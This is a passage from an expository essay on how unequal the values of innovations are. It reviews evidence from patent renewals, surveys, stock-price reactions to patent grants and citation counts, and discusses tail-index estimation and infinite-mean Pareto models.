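One response is to also consider how many countries the owner seeks protection in. Each country charges its own fees, so a more valuable invention justifies protection in more of them. Vigil and Zhang describe a model by Deng that combines this choice with later renewals, for European applications filed between 1980 and 1985. Over the lives of these patent families (the patents on one invention in different countries), the top tenth held 85 percent of the value in pharmaceuticals and 86 percent in electronics, while the bottom half held less than 1 percent.

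Those shares are higher than most of the single-country estimates, and the additional choice separates inventions that would otherwise look alike. But it only raises the largest return that renewal decisions can reveal. If ten countries each charged $400 for the final year, an owner who paid them all would reveal a combined return of at least $4,000, which is still far too low a threshold to distinguish a good patent from an extraordinary one.

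Sale prices and licence payments have no such ceiling, but they often cover whole portfolios. Vigil and Zhang suggest using published value distributions, including those from renewal studies, to divide a portfolio's price among its patents. That may be reasonable in a patent lawsuit, but prices divided this way can't provide an independent check on the same distributions.

Surveys are the most useful supplement, because researchers can ask directly about the patents that owners renewed to the end. The survey of full-term German patents included one worth about a billion marks, or roughly $550 million at the 1980 exchange rate. The lognormal predicts a value of $3 million for the best of 20,000 patents. The surveyed price includes profits that the owner could have earned without a patent, but those would have to make up more than 99 percent of the price to close the gap. Unless that valuation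 was wildly wrong, the lognormal estimated from German renewals has too thin a tail.

Combining the two sources is still useful, because renewals show how many patents are worth less than the last fee and a survey can fill in the values above it. The estimate of the far tail then depends on a few owners' answers, which may be wrong.

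## Patent values inferred from stock-price reactions

Share prices can reveal much larger patent values than renewal fees can. If investors learn that a company has won a patent worth a billion dollars, the company's market value should rise by up to that amount.

Economists first used this idea to estimate averages. In a 1985 study of 120 companies, Pakes estimated that one unexpected patent was associated with an $810,000 increase in market value. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) found that one extra citation per patent was associated with about 3 percent more market value. These results don't show the shape of the tail because they don't give the values of individual patents. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues estimated a separate value for each of 1.8 million patents.

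### From a price move to a patent value

The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day. Kogan and colleagues take the return on the owner's shares from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return on the whole market. They treat the result, R, as the sum of v (the value of the patent as a fraction of the company's market value) and noise from unrelated news.

To separate the two, they assume that the noise is normal with standard deviation s, and that v follows the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, so that no patent has a negative value. The expected v for a given return is then

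E[v | R] = δR + s√δ × φ(z)/Φ(z), with z = R√δ/s

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) the area to its left. Here δ is the signal-to-noise ratio, σᵥ²/(σᵥ² + s²), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the full normal curve behind v. Squared returns are about 1.5 percent larger around grants than at other times, which implies a δ of 0.0145. Kogan and colleagues use this figure for every company in every year, but let s vary.

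The value of one patent is

(1/N) × 1/(1 − π) × E[v | R] × M

where M is the company's market value on the day before the grant and N is the number of patents it receives that day. The term with π corrects for what investors already expected. About 56 percent of applications succeed, so Kogan and colleagues assume that the price already includes 56 percent of the patent's value and that the grant adds the other 44 percent.

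Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives two patents on a Tuesday. Its noise s is 4 percent, and its shares beat the market by 4 percent over the three days. Then z is 0.12, and E[v | R] is 0.058 + 0.348 = 0.406 percent of market value, or $40.6 million. Dividing by 0.44 gives $92 million for both patents, or $46 million each.

If the shares had instead fallen by 4 percent, the estimate would still be $41 million per patent. A 20 percent rise, which would add $2 billion to the company's market value, would give $58 million. The return has a small effect because the formula treats nearly all of it as noise. Market value has a much larger effect. A company worth $100 billion with the same returns would get estimates ten times as large.

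### The estimated values and their link to citations and growth

The sample covers patents issued to American public companies from 1926 to 2010. In 1982 dollars, the median value is $3.2 million, the mean $10.4 million, the 95th percentile $38 million and the 99th percentile $121 million. The most valuable tenth of patents account for about 60 percent of the total value, estimated by interpolating between the published percentiles. This is well below the 88 percent in the German survey.

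Stoffman, Woeppel and Yavuz have since updated the links between patents and companies in *Patent–CRSP match, 1926-2017*. A later release by Zheng, Xu and colleagues, *KPSS patent assignees to firms*, extends the patent values and citations to 2022.

Kogan and colleagues checked their estimates against later citations, a common measure of a patent's technical importance. Around the median, one more citation is associated with a value 0.1 to 3.2 percent higher, depending on the controls. The low figure comes from comparing patents of the same company in the same year. To test whether this weak link was real, they gave every patent a random grant date within its actual grant year, recalculated the values, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates from the random dates centred on zero, while the estimate from the true dates was clearly positive. Share prices around grants therefore carry some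 information about individual patents.

The estimates also predict company growth. Kogan and colleagues added up the value of each company's new patents in a year and divided by its assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure went with 4.6 percent more profit and 2.5 percent more employment after five years. The same increase among a company's competitors went with 3.8 percent less profit and 2.7 percent less employment, which economists call creative destruction. When Kogan and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead, a company's own patents still predicted growth, but competitors' patents didn't predict decline. This suggests that the stock-market measure tracks private value more closely than citations do.

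The estimates depend directly on market value, so companies that investors already expected to grow would score highly even if their patents were ordinary. When Kogan and colleagues divided the estimates by market value instead of assets, the effects were similar but about a third smaller. They also caution that the relationship with growth may not be causal.

### Expected grants and the average value

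The average estimate is probably too high. Under the model's assumptions, a grant should raise the owner's shares by the average v, which is 0.32 percent. But in their *Online Appendix to “Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation and Growth”* (2016), Kogan and colleagues report that the actual difference in returns between grant days and other days is 0.02 percent. Lu (2019), in a master's thesis, found no significant positive returns around grants in general, perhaps because noise hides them. Kogan and colleagues concede that their values look "a bit high" compared with survey answers, but argue that differences between patents can still be meaningful. Allowing a nonzero mean for the normal curve behind v lowers the median to $1.8 million.

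Part of the excess comes from treating π, the chance that an application succeeds, as constant. Since late 2000, the patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, so investors can see how long an application has been pending. Wang (2023), in *Valuation of Patents using Stock Market Responses*, modelled how the chance of success falls as the wait grows. A grant after a long wait is more of a surprise, so the stock-price reaction should need a smaller correction. If π falls from 0.56 to 0.3, the multiplier falls from 2.27 to 1.43. Wang found that ignoring this decline overstates the average value by more than 50 percent.

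For older patents, investors may have learned what the invention was only when the patent issued. The price would then move partly because they revised their estimate of the invention's value, and δ would be too high. Kogan and colleagues tested for this by comparing applications filed just before and just after the publication rules changed. They found no significant difference in volatility at grant, but the test was weak because the estimated difference was twice as large as the entire effect from which they calculate δ.

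Investors can also learn about an invention from scientific papers. In *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions*, Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025) studied drug patents whose inventions also appeared in such papers, and found sizable market reactions as early as the paper's publication. A three-day window around the patent grant misses that part of the value.

### Why very valuable patents look ordinary

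Errors in the average would matter little for the tail if they scaled every value equally. The method also shrinks large values towards the average, which is a more serious problem. As R grows, the slope of E[v | R] approaches δ but never exceeds it. If a company receives a single patent and that patent is worth an extra $1 billion, the estimate therefore rises by at most $14.5 million, and by only about $5 million for returns near zero.

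In one of Kogan and colleagues' examples, the biotechnology company Genex received a patent on a type of engineered protein in 1990, and its shares beat the market by 67 percent in three days. The researchers searched the news and found no other likely cause. If the noise was 10 percent, the formula attributes only about 1.4 of those 67 percentage points to the patent.

In *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) prove in general that, under the model's assumptions, the estimates have the same mean as the true values but a smaller variance, and tend to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. In their simulations, the variance shrank by an order of magnitude and much of the skew disappeared. The simulations assumed that patents explain a larger share of price movements than Kogan and colleagues found in real data.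 With a δ of 0.0145, the estimates for one company in one year have only about 0.5 percent of the variance that the model assumes.

Replacing the half-normal distribution doesn't fix this. Kogan and colleagues also tried an exponential distribution for v, and a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1, for both v and the noise. The Cauchy allows enormous patent values but also equally extreme noise, so a large price jump is still much more likely to be noise. Filtered returns under these alternatives had correlations of 84 to 89 percent with the originals.

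Dividing the estimated value equally among patents issued to a company on the same day removes still more of the tail. If a company receives 50 patents on the same day, and one is worth $500 million while the others are worthless, even a perfect estimate of the total would give each patent $10 million. Kogan and colleagues say their method would value an IBM patent on reserving airplane restrooms at almost nothing, because IBM's share price slipped slightly when the patent was issued. But a slight fall barely lowers the estimate, and any other patent IBM received that day would get the same value.

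Arora and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer (2025), which divides each day's total among the patents according to characteristics that were public at the time. Wang avoids the problem by using only patents that were their owner's sole grant that day. Neither approach removes the shrinkage in the day's total.

Many researchers have used these values to compare types of patent. For example, in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, Krieger (2024) related the values of 1.2 million patents to how closely they build on scientific papers. Arora and colleagues object that the method assumes the same distribution for all of a company's patents in a given year, which understates any difference between types. They recommend using raw returns, or a version of the method with a separate distribution for each of the two types being compared. With these alternatives,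 science-based patents and those from large teams still looked more valuable, by a wider margin than before, but the results for research done abroad depended on the method. They don't consider the original method flawed, and they find that its values work well for predicting other outcomes if researchers adjust the standard errors.

### The tail without firm size

Most of the heavy tail in the dollar estimates comes from multiplying by market value, since the formula strongly shrinks large values. The table compares estimates before and after that multiplication, using the percentiles in Kogan and colleagues' appendix. The first two rows give the filtered return E[v | R], which covers all the patents a company receives on one day. The last two give the final value per patent in millions of 1982 dollars.

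| Estimate and assumption | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered return, half-normal | 0.27% | 0.53% | 1.07% | 4.0 |
| Filtered return, Cauchy | 0.13% | 0.27% | 0.55% | 4.2 |
| Dollars, half-normal | 3.2 | 22.1 | 121.4 | 37.7 |
| Dollars, Cauchy | 1.5 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 39.5 |

Under the half-normal assumption, dollar values rise by a factor of 5.5 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, as in a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.35. The filtered returns only double, which corresponds to an index of about 3.3. The top tenth of patents accounts for 60 percent of the total dollar value but roughly a quarter of the total filtered returns. Using the Cauchy assumption instead halves the values but leaves both indices almost unchanged.

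Even the modest spread in filtered returns has little to do with patents. If returns are normally distributed, the formula puts the 99th percentile of filtered returns for one company in one year only about 14 percent above the median. Most of the remaining spread reflects differences in volatility. Because δ is fixed, a company whose returns are twice as noisy has patents that appear twice as valuable relative to its size.

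Kogan and colleagues' regressions are consistent with this. Citations, technology class and year together explain 21 percent of the variance in the logarithm of patent value. Adding the company's market value raises the share to 71 percent, and also allowing a separate average for each company in each year raises it to 95 percent. Differences between patents that the same company received in the same year therefore account for at most 5 percent of the variance.

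Kogan and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by market value. The average patent was worth $0.3 million in the bottom fifth and $19.1 million in the top fifth, but citations per patent, adjusted for grant year, were almost the same, at 2.2 and 2.3.

Some of this gap may be real, since a large company can use an invention in more products. *Invention Value, Inventive Capability, and the Large Firm Advantage*, a study of 2,786 public companies by Arora, Cohen and colleagues, found that the average value of inventions rises with company size while their average quality declines. But the stock-market method would produce a gap even if patents at large and small companies were worth the same, because it assumes that patents account for the same share of price variation at both. Arora and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the method's values across companies or industries, and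 most of the tail comes from such comparisons.

The index of 1.35 thus mostly describes how unequal companies are, and would be a poor basis for a prior on the technical size of improvements. The index of 3.3 would be a poor basis too, because the formula would give a thin tail even if a few patents were worth thousands of times as much as the rest. A more direct test would compare how often share prices jump on grant days and on other days, without assuming a distribution for patent values. It would also need to account for days on which a company receives many patents.

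## Citation counts of papers and patents

Citation counts exist for millions of papers and patents, and they don't depend directly on the size of the inventor's company because they aren't based on a share price or a market. The survey of German patents had five cases in its top class, while a single year's scientific papers can include dozens with more than a thousand citations. This makes citations the best data for studying the shape of a far tail, but it isn't obvious what quantity they measure.

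### From one power law to many lognormals

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price was the first to suggest that highly cited papers follow a power law. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he recalls his earlier finding that the number of papers with n citations in a year is roughly proportional to n raised to a power between −2.5 and −3. Those are density exponents, so the tail index is between 1.5 and 2.

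The tail index depends on the length of the period over which citations are counted. Price found tail indices of 4.0, 2.3 and 1.4 in citation indexes covering three months, one year and five years. The one-year figure came from almost 1.9 million papers, but the other two came from hand counts of about 6,000 each, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

*How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted citations up to June 1997 for 783,339 papers published in 1981. About 47 percent had no citations, and 81 percent had ten or fewer. There were 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations, 282 with more than 500 and 64 with more than 1,000. The number with more than 200 is 33 times the number with more than 1,000, which corresponds to a tail index of about 2.2. Redner plotted citations against rank and got 2.1. Fitting straight lines to the histogram gave 1.6 to 1.8, another example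 of how unreliable that method is.

Clauset and colleagues refitted the same papers by maximum likelihood and found an index of 2.16, with a standard error of 0.06, for papers with at least 160 citations, which make up less than half a percent of the cohort. A lognormal fitted this part of the data equally well.

Redner's sample mixed all the sciences, and fields differ widely in how much their authors cite. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compared 20 samples, each from one field and one year. Papers from 1999 averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.7 in aerospace engineering, and a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology. When each paper's count was divided by the average for its field and year, the distributions nearly coincided, close to a lognormal with σ² = 1.3 (σ = 1.14). The separate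 estimates of σ² ranged from 1.0 to 1.8.

With σ = 1.14, the top tenth of papers receives Φ(1.14 − 1.28), or 44 percent, of the citations. Citations are thus spread far more evenly than the German patent values, where σ was about 2.46. But Radicchi and colleagues left out papers with no citations. If half of a field's papers have none, the top tenth of all its papers is the top fifth of the cited ones, and its share rises to Φ(1.14 − 0.84), or 62 percent.

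Mixing fields also fattens the tail. The 1981 papers with at least one citation averaged 16.2 citations. Under a lognormal with that average and σ = 1.14, about six of them would have more than 1,000 citations, but 64 did. The lognormal fits single fields better, though not perfectly. The most cited mathematics paper from 1999 had 32 times its field's average, and the largest of as many lognormal draws as there were papers would typically be about 34 times the average. The most cited haematology paper from 2004 had 65 times its field's average, compared with an expected 35 times.

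### How universal is the curve?

Citation distributions differ between fields even when each paper's citations are divided by its field's average, which weakens one reason to expect machine learning to follow the same curve. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) compared 184 fields. Across all of them, a tenth of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average. If the distribution were universal, about a tenth of the papers in each field would be above that line. The share was below 9 percent or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the materials science of paper and wood.

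Much of the disagreement comes from uncited papers. Without them, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, where 14 were expected. But the remaining differences were partly systematic, since fields that deviated in 1999 tended to deviate in the same direction in 1994. Shares of 7 to 14 percent are still fairly similar for most purposes. The larger worry is that results for the top tenth are weak evidence about the top thousandth.

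Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, fitted three distributions to the citation counts of papers from 2004 in 20 subjects. They concluded that the power law is unsuitable for a single subject and year, even for estimating the slope of the tail. The lognormal fitted some subjects best, and a "hooked" power law, which adds a constant to the citation count before applying the power law, fitted others best. The parameter estimates for both seemed unreliable.

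Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested for a power law in the five-year citation counts of the 2.2 million most cited papers published in 27 fields between 1998 and 2002. He rejected the power law in 13 fields. In the other 14, the tail index ranged from 2.24 to 3.69, but the power law usually covered less than 1 percent of papers and was rarely distinguishable from a lognormal. An earlier study by Albarrán and Ruiz-Castillo, which Brzezinski summarises, rejected the power law in only 5 of 22 fields and also found high tail indices, mostly above 2.5.

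The table gives some of Brzezinski's results, with his density exponents converted to tail indices.

| Field | Citations at which the fitted tail starts | Tail index | Share of papers in the tail | Power law plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 26 | 1.78 | 3.0% | No |
| Medicine | 59 | 2.07 | 1.7% | No |
| Mathematics | 24 | 2.11 | 2.1% | No |
| Physics and astronomy | 61 | 2.35 | 0.9% | Yes |
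| Chemistry | 41 | 2.40 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Neuroscience | 135 | 3.69 | 0.1% | Yes |

Computer science has the lowest power-law index of all 27 fields, at 1.78, but the power law fits its citation counts badly and the lognormal fits significantly better. The index therefore overstates how often the very highest counts occur, and it doesn't show that advances in computer science are unusually unequal.

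None of these studies reports machine learning separately. Brzezinski's computer science papers are a poor stand-in because they predate modern deep learning and include only journal articles, while machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. In Radicchi and colleagues' sample of 704 papers in cybernetics, a branch of computer science, σ² was exactly 1.3, which is weak evidence that the field is ordinary. Recent machine-learning papers would be a hard test, because Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations for only three years.

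### How success breeds success

Citations can be heavy-tailed even if the merit of papers is not. Price explained the heavy tail by cumulative advantage, in which a paper with many citations is more visible and so attracts more.

His simplest version uses urns. Give each of 1,200 papers an urn with one red ball and one black ball, and draw a ball. If it is red, the paper gets a citation, and you put the ball back with an extra red one and draw again. If it is black, the paper's career is over. Half the papers get a first citation. Their urns now hold two red balls and one black, so two-thirds of them get a second, and three-quarters of those get a third. The chance of reaching at least n citations is

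1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

So 600 papers get at least one citation, 400 at least two, 100 at least 11 and 10 at least 119. Without the extra red balls, the number of papers would halve at every draw, and we would expect fewer than one to reach 11 citations.

This is a power law with a tail index of 1, and hence an infinite mean, even though all the urns started out the same. Starting with two black balls instead of one changes the chance to 2/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], which has a tail index of 2. That is close to what Redner found, although the model includes no differences in merit.

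In Price's fuller model, new papers keep arriving, and the probability that a new citation goes to a particular existing paper is proportional to one plus the number of citations that paper already has. The tail index is then 1 + 1/M, where M is the average number of citations per paper. Counting citations over a longer period raises M and lowers the index, which matches his data.

Later measurements support the basic idea. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) reports that the rate at which papers gained citations in one period was nearly proportional to the number they had received in the period before. This can happen even if authors don't know how popular a paper is. Suppose an author picks a random paper and then sometimes cites one of its references instead. A paper that appears in twice as many reference lists will gain citations this way twice as fast.

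*How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) points out that a lognormal fitted the citation counts of *Physical Review* papers better than a power law did. A growing literature should produce a power law if papers gain citations in exact proportion to those they already have, so this simple model is incomplete.

### Patents that are born equal

Age explains much of the heavy tail in citation counts. In Price's fuller model, the most-cited papers are mostly old ones, which had a head start. His urn game sets no limit on how many turns a lucky paper gets. If papers of the same age compete for the same citations, proportional feedback produces a thin, exponential tail.

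Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, a preliminary draft, tested this on 50,263 patents that American inventors applied for in 1989. By 1999 they had 341,365 citations, with a maximum of 245. In his model, the chance that the next citation goes to a patent with c citations is proportional to

v₀ + c^b

where v₀ gives patents with no citations a chance and b is the strength of the feedback. With b = 1 and v₀ = 1.1, the model fits the bulk of patents well, but the real tail is much fatter. With b = 1.26 and v₀ = 2.0, it fits up to about 150 citations, which covers 99.98 percent of patents. A patent with 100 citations is then about 16 times as likely to receive the next one as a patent with 10.

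The exponent was similar for European patents, at 1.3, and was again 1.26 for American data-processing patents. The tail index settled between 3 and 4 in both the American and European data, which means a much thinner tail than that of surveyed patent values.

Sanditov suggests that a successful invention draws other inventors to the same problems, which makes the invention even more useful. Patents that start out equal can therefore end up with very unequal citation counts. But the shape of the tail in his model changes over time. With any b above 1, a single patent would eventually receive nearly all the new citations, so the tail index depends on when the citations are counted.

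The fit could be equally good if patents differed in usefulness from the start and past citations had no effect. Suppose each patent has a fixed usefulness that determines how often others cite it. If usefulness follows a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution with a roughly exponential tail), citation counts will have exactly the same distribution as in the model with b = 1. Patents with more citations will also go on to receive more, in the same proportion as in that model, because past citations are evidence of usefulness. Citation histories from one cohort therefore can't show, even in principle, whether differences in citations come entirely from luck or mostly from merit.

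Real papers probably have both, and interest in them fades. Redner, in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, found that between two and 20 years after publication, citations to a paper fall roughly in inverse proportion to its age. A model with all three ingredients makes the rate of new citations equal to

η × f(t) × (c + c₀)

where η is the paper's fitness, f(t) is a factor that declines with age and c₀ is a constant that gets new papers started. Adding this up over the paper's life gives an expected total of

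c = c₀(e^(ηF) − 1)

where F is the sum of f(t) over all ages. With c₀ = 10 and F = 1, papers with fitness 1, 2 and 3 end up with 17, 64 and 191 citations. Tripling the fitness multiplies the citations by 11.

If fitness follows a normal distribution, c + c₀ is lognormal. This would explain the curve that Radicchi and colleagues found, even if no paper is hundreds of times better than another. The logarithm of a paper's citations could then be a better guide to its merit than the raw count. Citation counts alone can't confirm this explanation, because other combinations of fitness and feedback produce similar curves.

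### Do citations track value?

The best-known early evidence that citations track value is the economist Manuel Trajtenberg's study of CT scanner patents, *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990). He estimated the social value of new scanner models from the demand for them, then compared it over time with patent counts weighted by citations. Sanditov reports that the weighted counts were significantly correlated with social value. The correlation was strongest when a patent's weight rose faster than its citation count, as citations to the power 1.3 or 1.5.

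If value rises as citations to the power 1.3, a tail index of 3.5 for citations becomes 3.5/1.3, or 2.7, for value, which means a heavier tail. But Trajtenberg's result concerns totals for one technology, in which much of the luck of individual patents averages out. It doesn't show that the exponent holds for single patents, let alone for the most valuable ones.

Harhoff and colleagues compared citations to individual patents with owners' valuations of 964 American and German inventions. The more valuable the owner thought the invention, the more citations its patent later received. The PatVal survey and the stock-market estimates also show that more valuable patents tend to receive more citations, but the correlation is weak in both. Sanditov also cites work by Hall, Trajtenberg and Jaffe, who found that citations had a significant effect on a company's market value when its patents had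 many citations, but not when they had few.

Citations measure value only loosely, partly because of how they arise. Patent examiners and attorneys add many of them, and inventors often learn about the earlier patent only when they apply for their own. Scientists also cite papers for reasons other than the size of the advance. The most cited paper in Price's data was a 1951 article by Lowry and colleagues on a method for measuring protein. It had 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, nearly five times as many as the second most cited paper. Biologists used the method constantly, but few would call it five times as great a discovery as any other in the period.

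### Measuring importance from text

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy, 2021) compares the wording of patents instead of counting citations. A patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones, so a patent that introduces terms later inventors adopt will score highly. The method works for nineteenth-century patents, which have no systematic citation record, and it doesn't depend on what an examiner chose to cite.

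Text-based scores have some of the same weaknesses, though. Later patents may share a patent's vocabulary because the whole field was growing, not because that patent was important. The scores also have no natural unit, so a different measure of similarity between texts could keep the ranking of patents while changing the tail of the distribution. The scores are therefore more useful for identifying important patents than for estimating how much more important they are than others.

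### From citations to the size of an advance

Citation counts, too, show at most how unequal a field's advances are, not their absolute size. The total number of citations in a field equals the number of references in its papers, and reference lists don't get ten times longer when discoveries get ten times larger. Dividing by the field's average removes any remaining information about absolute size. Two fields could therefore have identical citation distributions even if one progressed far faster than the other.

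Even that requires knowing how citations grow with the size of an advance. Suppose machine-learning papers have a tail index of 2.2, like the papers from 1981, and that a 1.1x compute-equivalent gain is just large enough to put a paper in the tail. If citations are proportional to log gain, a paper with ten times as many citations as one at that threshold has a gain of 1.1 to the tenth power, or 2.6x. About one in 160 of the papers in the tail would have a larger gain.

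Now suppose that citations rise as a power of the multiplier itself, and that a paper with a 1.5x gain gets ten times as many citations as one with a 1.1x gain. The same one in 160 would then exceed 1.5x, and only about one in a million would exceed 2.6x. Both assumptions produce the same citation counts, so choosing between them would require measured gains for a sample of the papers.

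## Whether the average value of an innovation is infinite

Financial returns to innovations have a much fatter tail than patent citations. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found tail indices of 3 to 5 for citations and around 0.6 to 1 for returns. The working-paper version, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), put the index for returns at around 0.7. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Silverberg and Verspagen conclude that the variance of innovation values, and possibly the mean, may not exist.

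### How Silverberg and Verspagen estimated the tails

Their citation data came from two large sets from the European and US patent offices and Trajtenberg's small set on CT scanners. Their data on monetary value came from surveys in which Dutch and British respondents valued their own patents, and from Harvard's licence revenues. The distributions looked roughly lognormal over their whole range. The claim about low indices applies only to the tails.

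For the citations and licences, Silverberg and Verspagen used the Hill estimator and chose the cut-offs with a statistical rule instead of by eye. *Tail Index Estimation* (Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues, 2016) describes several such rules, including one by Drees and Kaufmann that Silverberg and Verspagen cite. That rule starts with only the largest observations and gradually adds smaller ones. If the tail is a true power law, the estimate should vary only as much as random noise allows. Once it varies more than that, observations from the body of the distribution are biasing it. The rule uses that point to calculate a cut-off that balances bias against noise.

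These rules often disagree. When Danielsson and colleagues applied several of them to the daily returns of 17,918 stocks, the average difference between two rules' estimates of the tail index ranged from 0.13 to 1.80, depending on the pair. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1. An estimate of 3 for citations would stay above 1 even if it were 1.80 too high, but if an estimate of 0.9 for financial returns were 0.13 too low, the true index would be above 1 and the mean would be finite.

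The Dutch and British surveys needed a different method because their values were grouped into ranges. If the tail is Pareto above a threshold t, the share of the tail that falls between a and b is

(t/a)^α − (t/b)^α

and the share in an open-ended top range starting at a is (t/a)^α. Maximum likelihood picks the α that makes the observed counts most probable. A useful feature is that nobody has to guess the average value in the top range, which caused so much trouble for the survey averages.

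Silverberg and Verspagen repeated their estimates for several definitions of the tail, because a Pareto tail should give about the same index wherever it is taken to start. For the PatVal survey, the same method gives an index of 0.65 if the tail starts at 1 million euros and 0.68 if it starts at 10 million.

The tails of the value and citation distributions differ too much for citations to be a simple stand-in for value. If value were a fixed power of citations, tail indices of 4 for citations and 0.8 for value would make it the fifth power, and a patent with twice as many citations would be worth 32 times as much. The exponents that worked best for CT scanners were only 1.3 to 1.5. More likely, citation counts miss much of what makes a few patents extremely valuable, such as the size of the market.

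### What an index below 1 does to averages

Suppose values follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.7 and a minimum of 1. The largest of n values is typically near n^(1/0.7), the level that one value in n exceeds. That is about 720 for a sample of 100 and 518,000 for a sample of 10,000. The sum grows at the same rate, so a sample 100 times larger has a sum about 720 times larger and an average about 7.2 times higher.

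The sum keeps pace with its largest term for the following reason. Call the largest value M. The other values are Pareto draws that happen to fall below M, and for large M they average about

α/(1 − α) × M^(1 − α)

About n innovations are worth less than the best one, whose value is M. Since n × M^(−α) averages 1 in large samples, their values add up to an average of α/(1 − α) times M. Including M, the total averages 1/(1 − α) times M, or 3.3 times M when the index α is 0.7. The best innovation therefore accounts for at least 30 percent of the total on average, however large the sample. With an index of 1.5, the best of 10,000 innovations would typically account for less than 2 percent.

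Averages can be unreliable even when the mean is finite. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, argue that any assessment of research over a period with only a few major discoveries will be highly unreliable. Lacking good data on research, they used cinema takings as a rough substitute and found tail indices of around 1.5. At that index the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so averages converge slowly. Halving the typical error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

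### Why spreading bets doesn't stabilise returns

Investors spread their money over many projects because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. This relies on the law of large numbers, which, as Chen and Wang point out, fails when the mean is infinite. Scherer and colleagues likewise concluded from their slopes below 1 that ever-larger portfolios may not reduce risk.

One-sided stable distributions show most clearly how diversification can fail when the mean is infinite. They take only positive values, have power-law tails with an index below 1, and keep their shape when independent draws are added. With an index of 0.7, the average of 100 draws has the same distribution as 7.2 times a single draw. The median and the gap between a good outcome and a bad one are both 7.2 times larger, so an investor with 100 projects is just as uncertain, in percentage terms, as an investor with one.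 If the variance were finite, the investor with 100 projects would face about a tenth of the uncertainty.

Spreading bets still raises the payoff. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that the average of several independent Pareto draws with infinite mean is at least as likely as a single draw to exceed any given target. An insurer's draws are losses, so diversifying leaves it worse off. When the draws are profits from research, anyone who prefers more money to less should diversify, even someone who enjoys risk.

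*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends the result to portfolios that are already diversified, and finds that spreading the money more evenly is even better. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), a later proof also covers projects with different Pareto distributions. These results require an infinite mean. If the mean is finite, a single project and an average of several identical ones have the same expected payoff, so neither can be better at every target. Diversifying then only narrows the spread, which appeals to investors who dislike risk.

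These theorems assume that a tenth of the stake earns a tenth of the payoff. That is reasonable for someone buying shares in ten start-ups, but a laboratory that splits its budget between ten projects may leave each with too little money to succeed.

An infinite mean can also make large companies look better at research than they are. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* shows that if sales per product have a tail index below 1, the return per innovation rises with the number of innovations. At an index of 0.7, a company with 10,000 products would typically earn about seven times as much per product as a company with 100. But a hundred small companies with 100 products each also have 10,000 products together, and the same expected share of any extremely large success. Most of the small companies earn little because one or two own the best products, and merging them would change who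 owns those products without creating more value.

### Finite wealth and the capped mean

One objection to an infinite mean is that no innovation can be worth more than all the wealth in the world. Chen and Wang accept this limit but argue that infinite-mean models can still describe the available data better than finite-mean models.

They also discuss the St. Petersburg paradox, where the objection is strongest. A player tosses a coin until the first tail and receives 2ⁿ dollars if it comes on toss n. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, but few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, or about $1.07 billion, the expected payoff falls to $31. Doubling the bank's wealth adds only a dollar, so the cap solves the problem here and its exact size hardly matters.

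The lottery has a tail index of 1, however, and the cap matters far more below that. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, if every value above H counts as H, the mean is

m × [(H/m)^(1 − α) − α] / (1 − α)

If innovations are worth at least $1 million and the index is 0.7, a cap of $100 billion on their value gives a mean of $103 million. Raising the cap to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, raises the mean to $835 million. The median is $2.7 million in both cases. With an index of 1.5, the same change in the cap would raise the mean by only about 0.2 percent, from $2.994 million to just under $3 million.

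Only one innovation in about 3,200 would reach the lower cap, and one in 400,000 the higher. In much smaller samples, the average behaves almost exactly as if there were no cap, and is usually well below the capped mean.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother correction. They transform the data so that the upper bound moves to infinity, fit a heavy tail to the transformed values, then reverse the transformation to get a finite "shadow" mean. A related paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), applies this method to war deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. For the lower thresholds, the shadow mean was almost three times the average death toll of the recorded wars.

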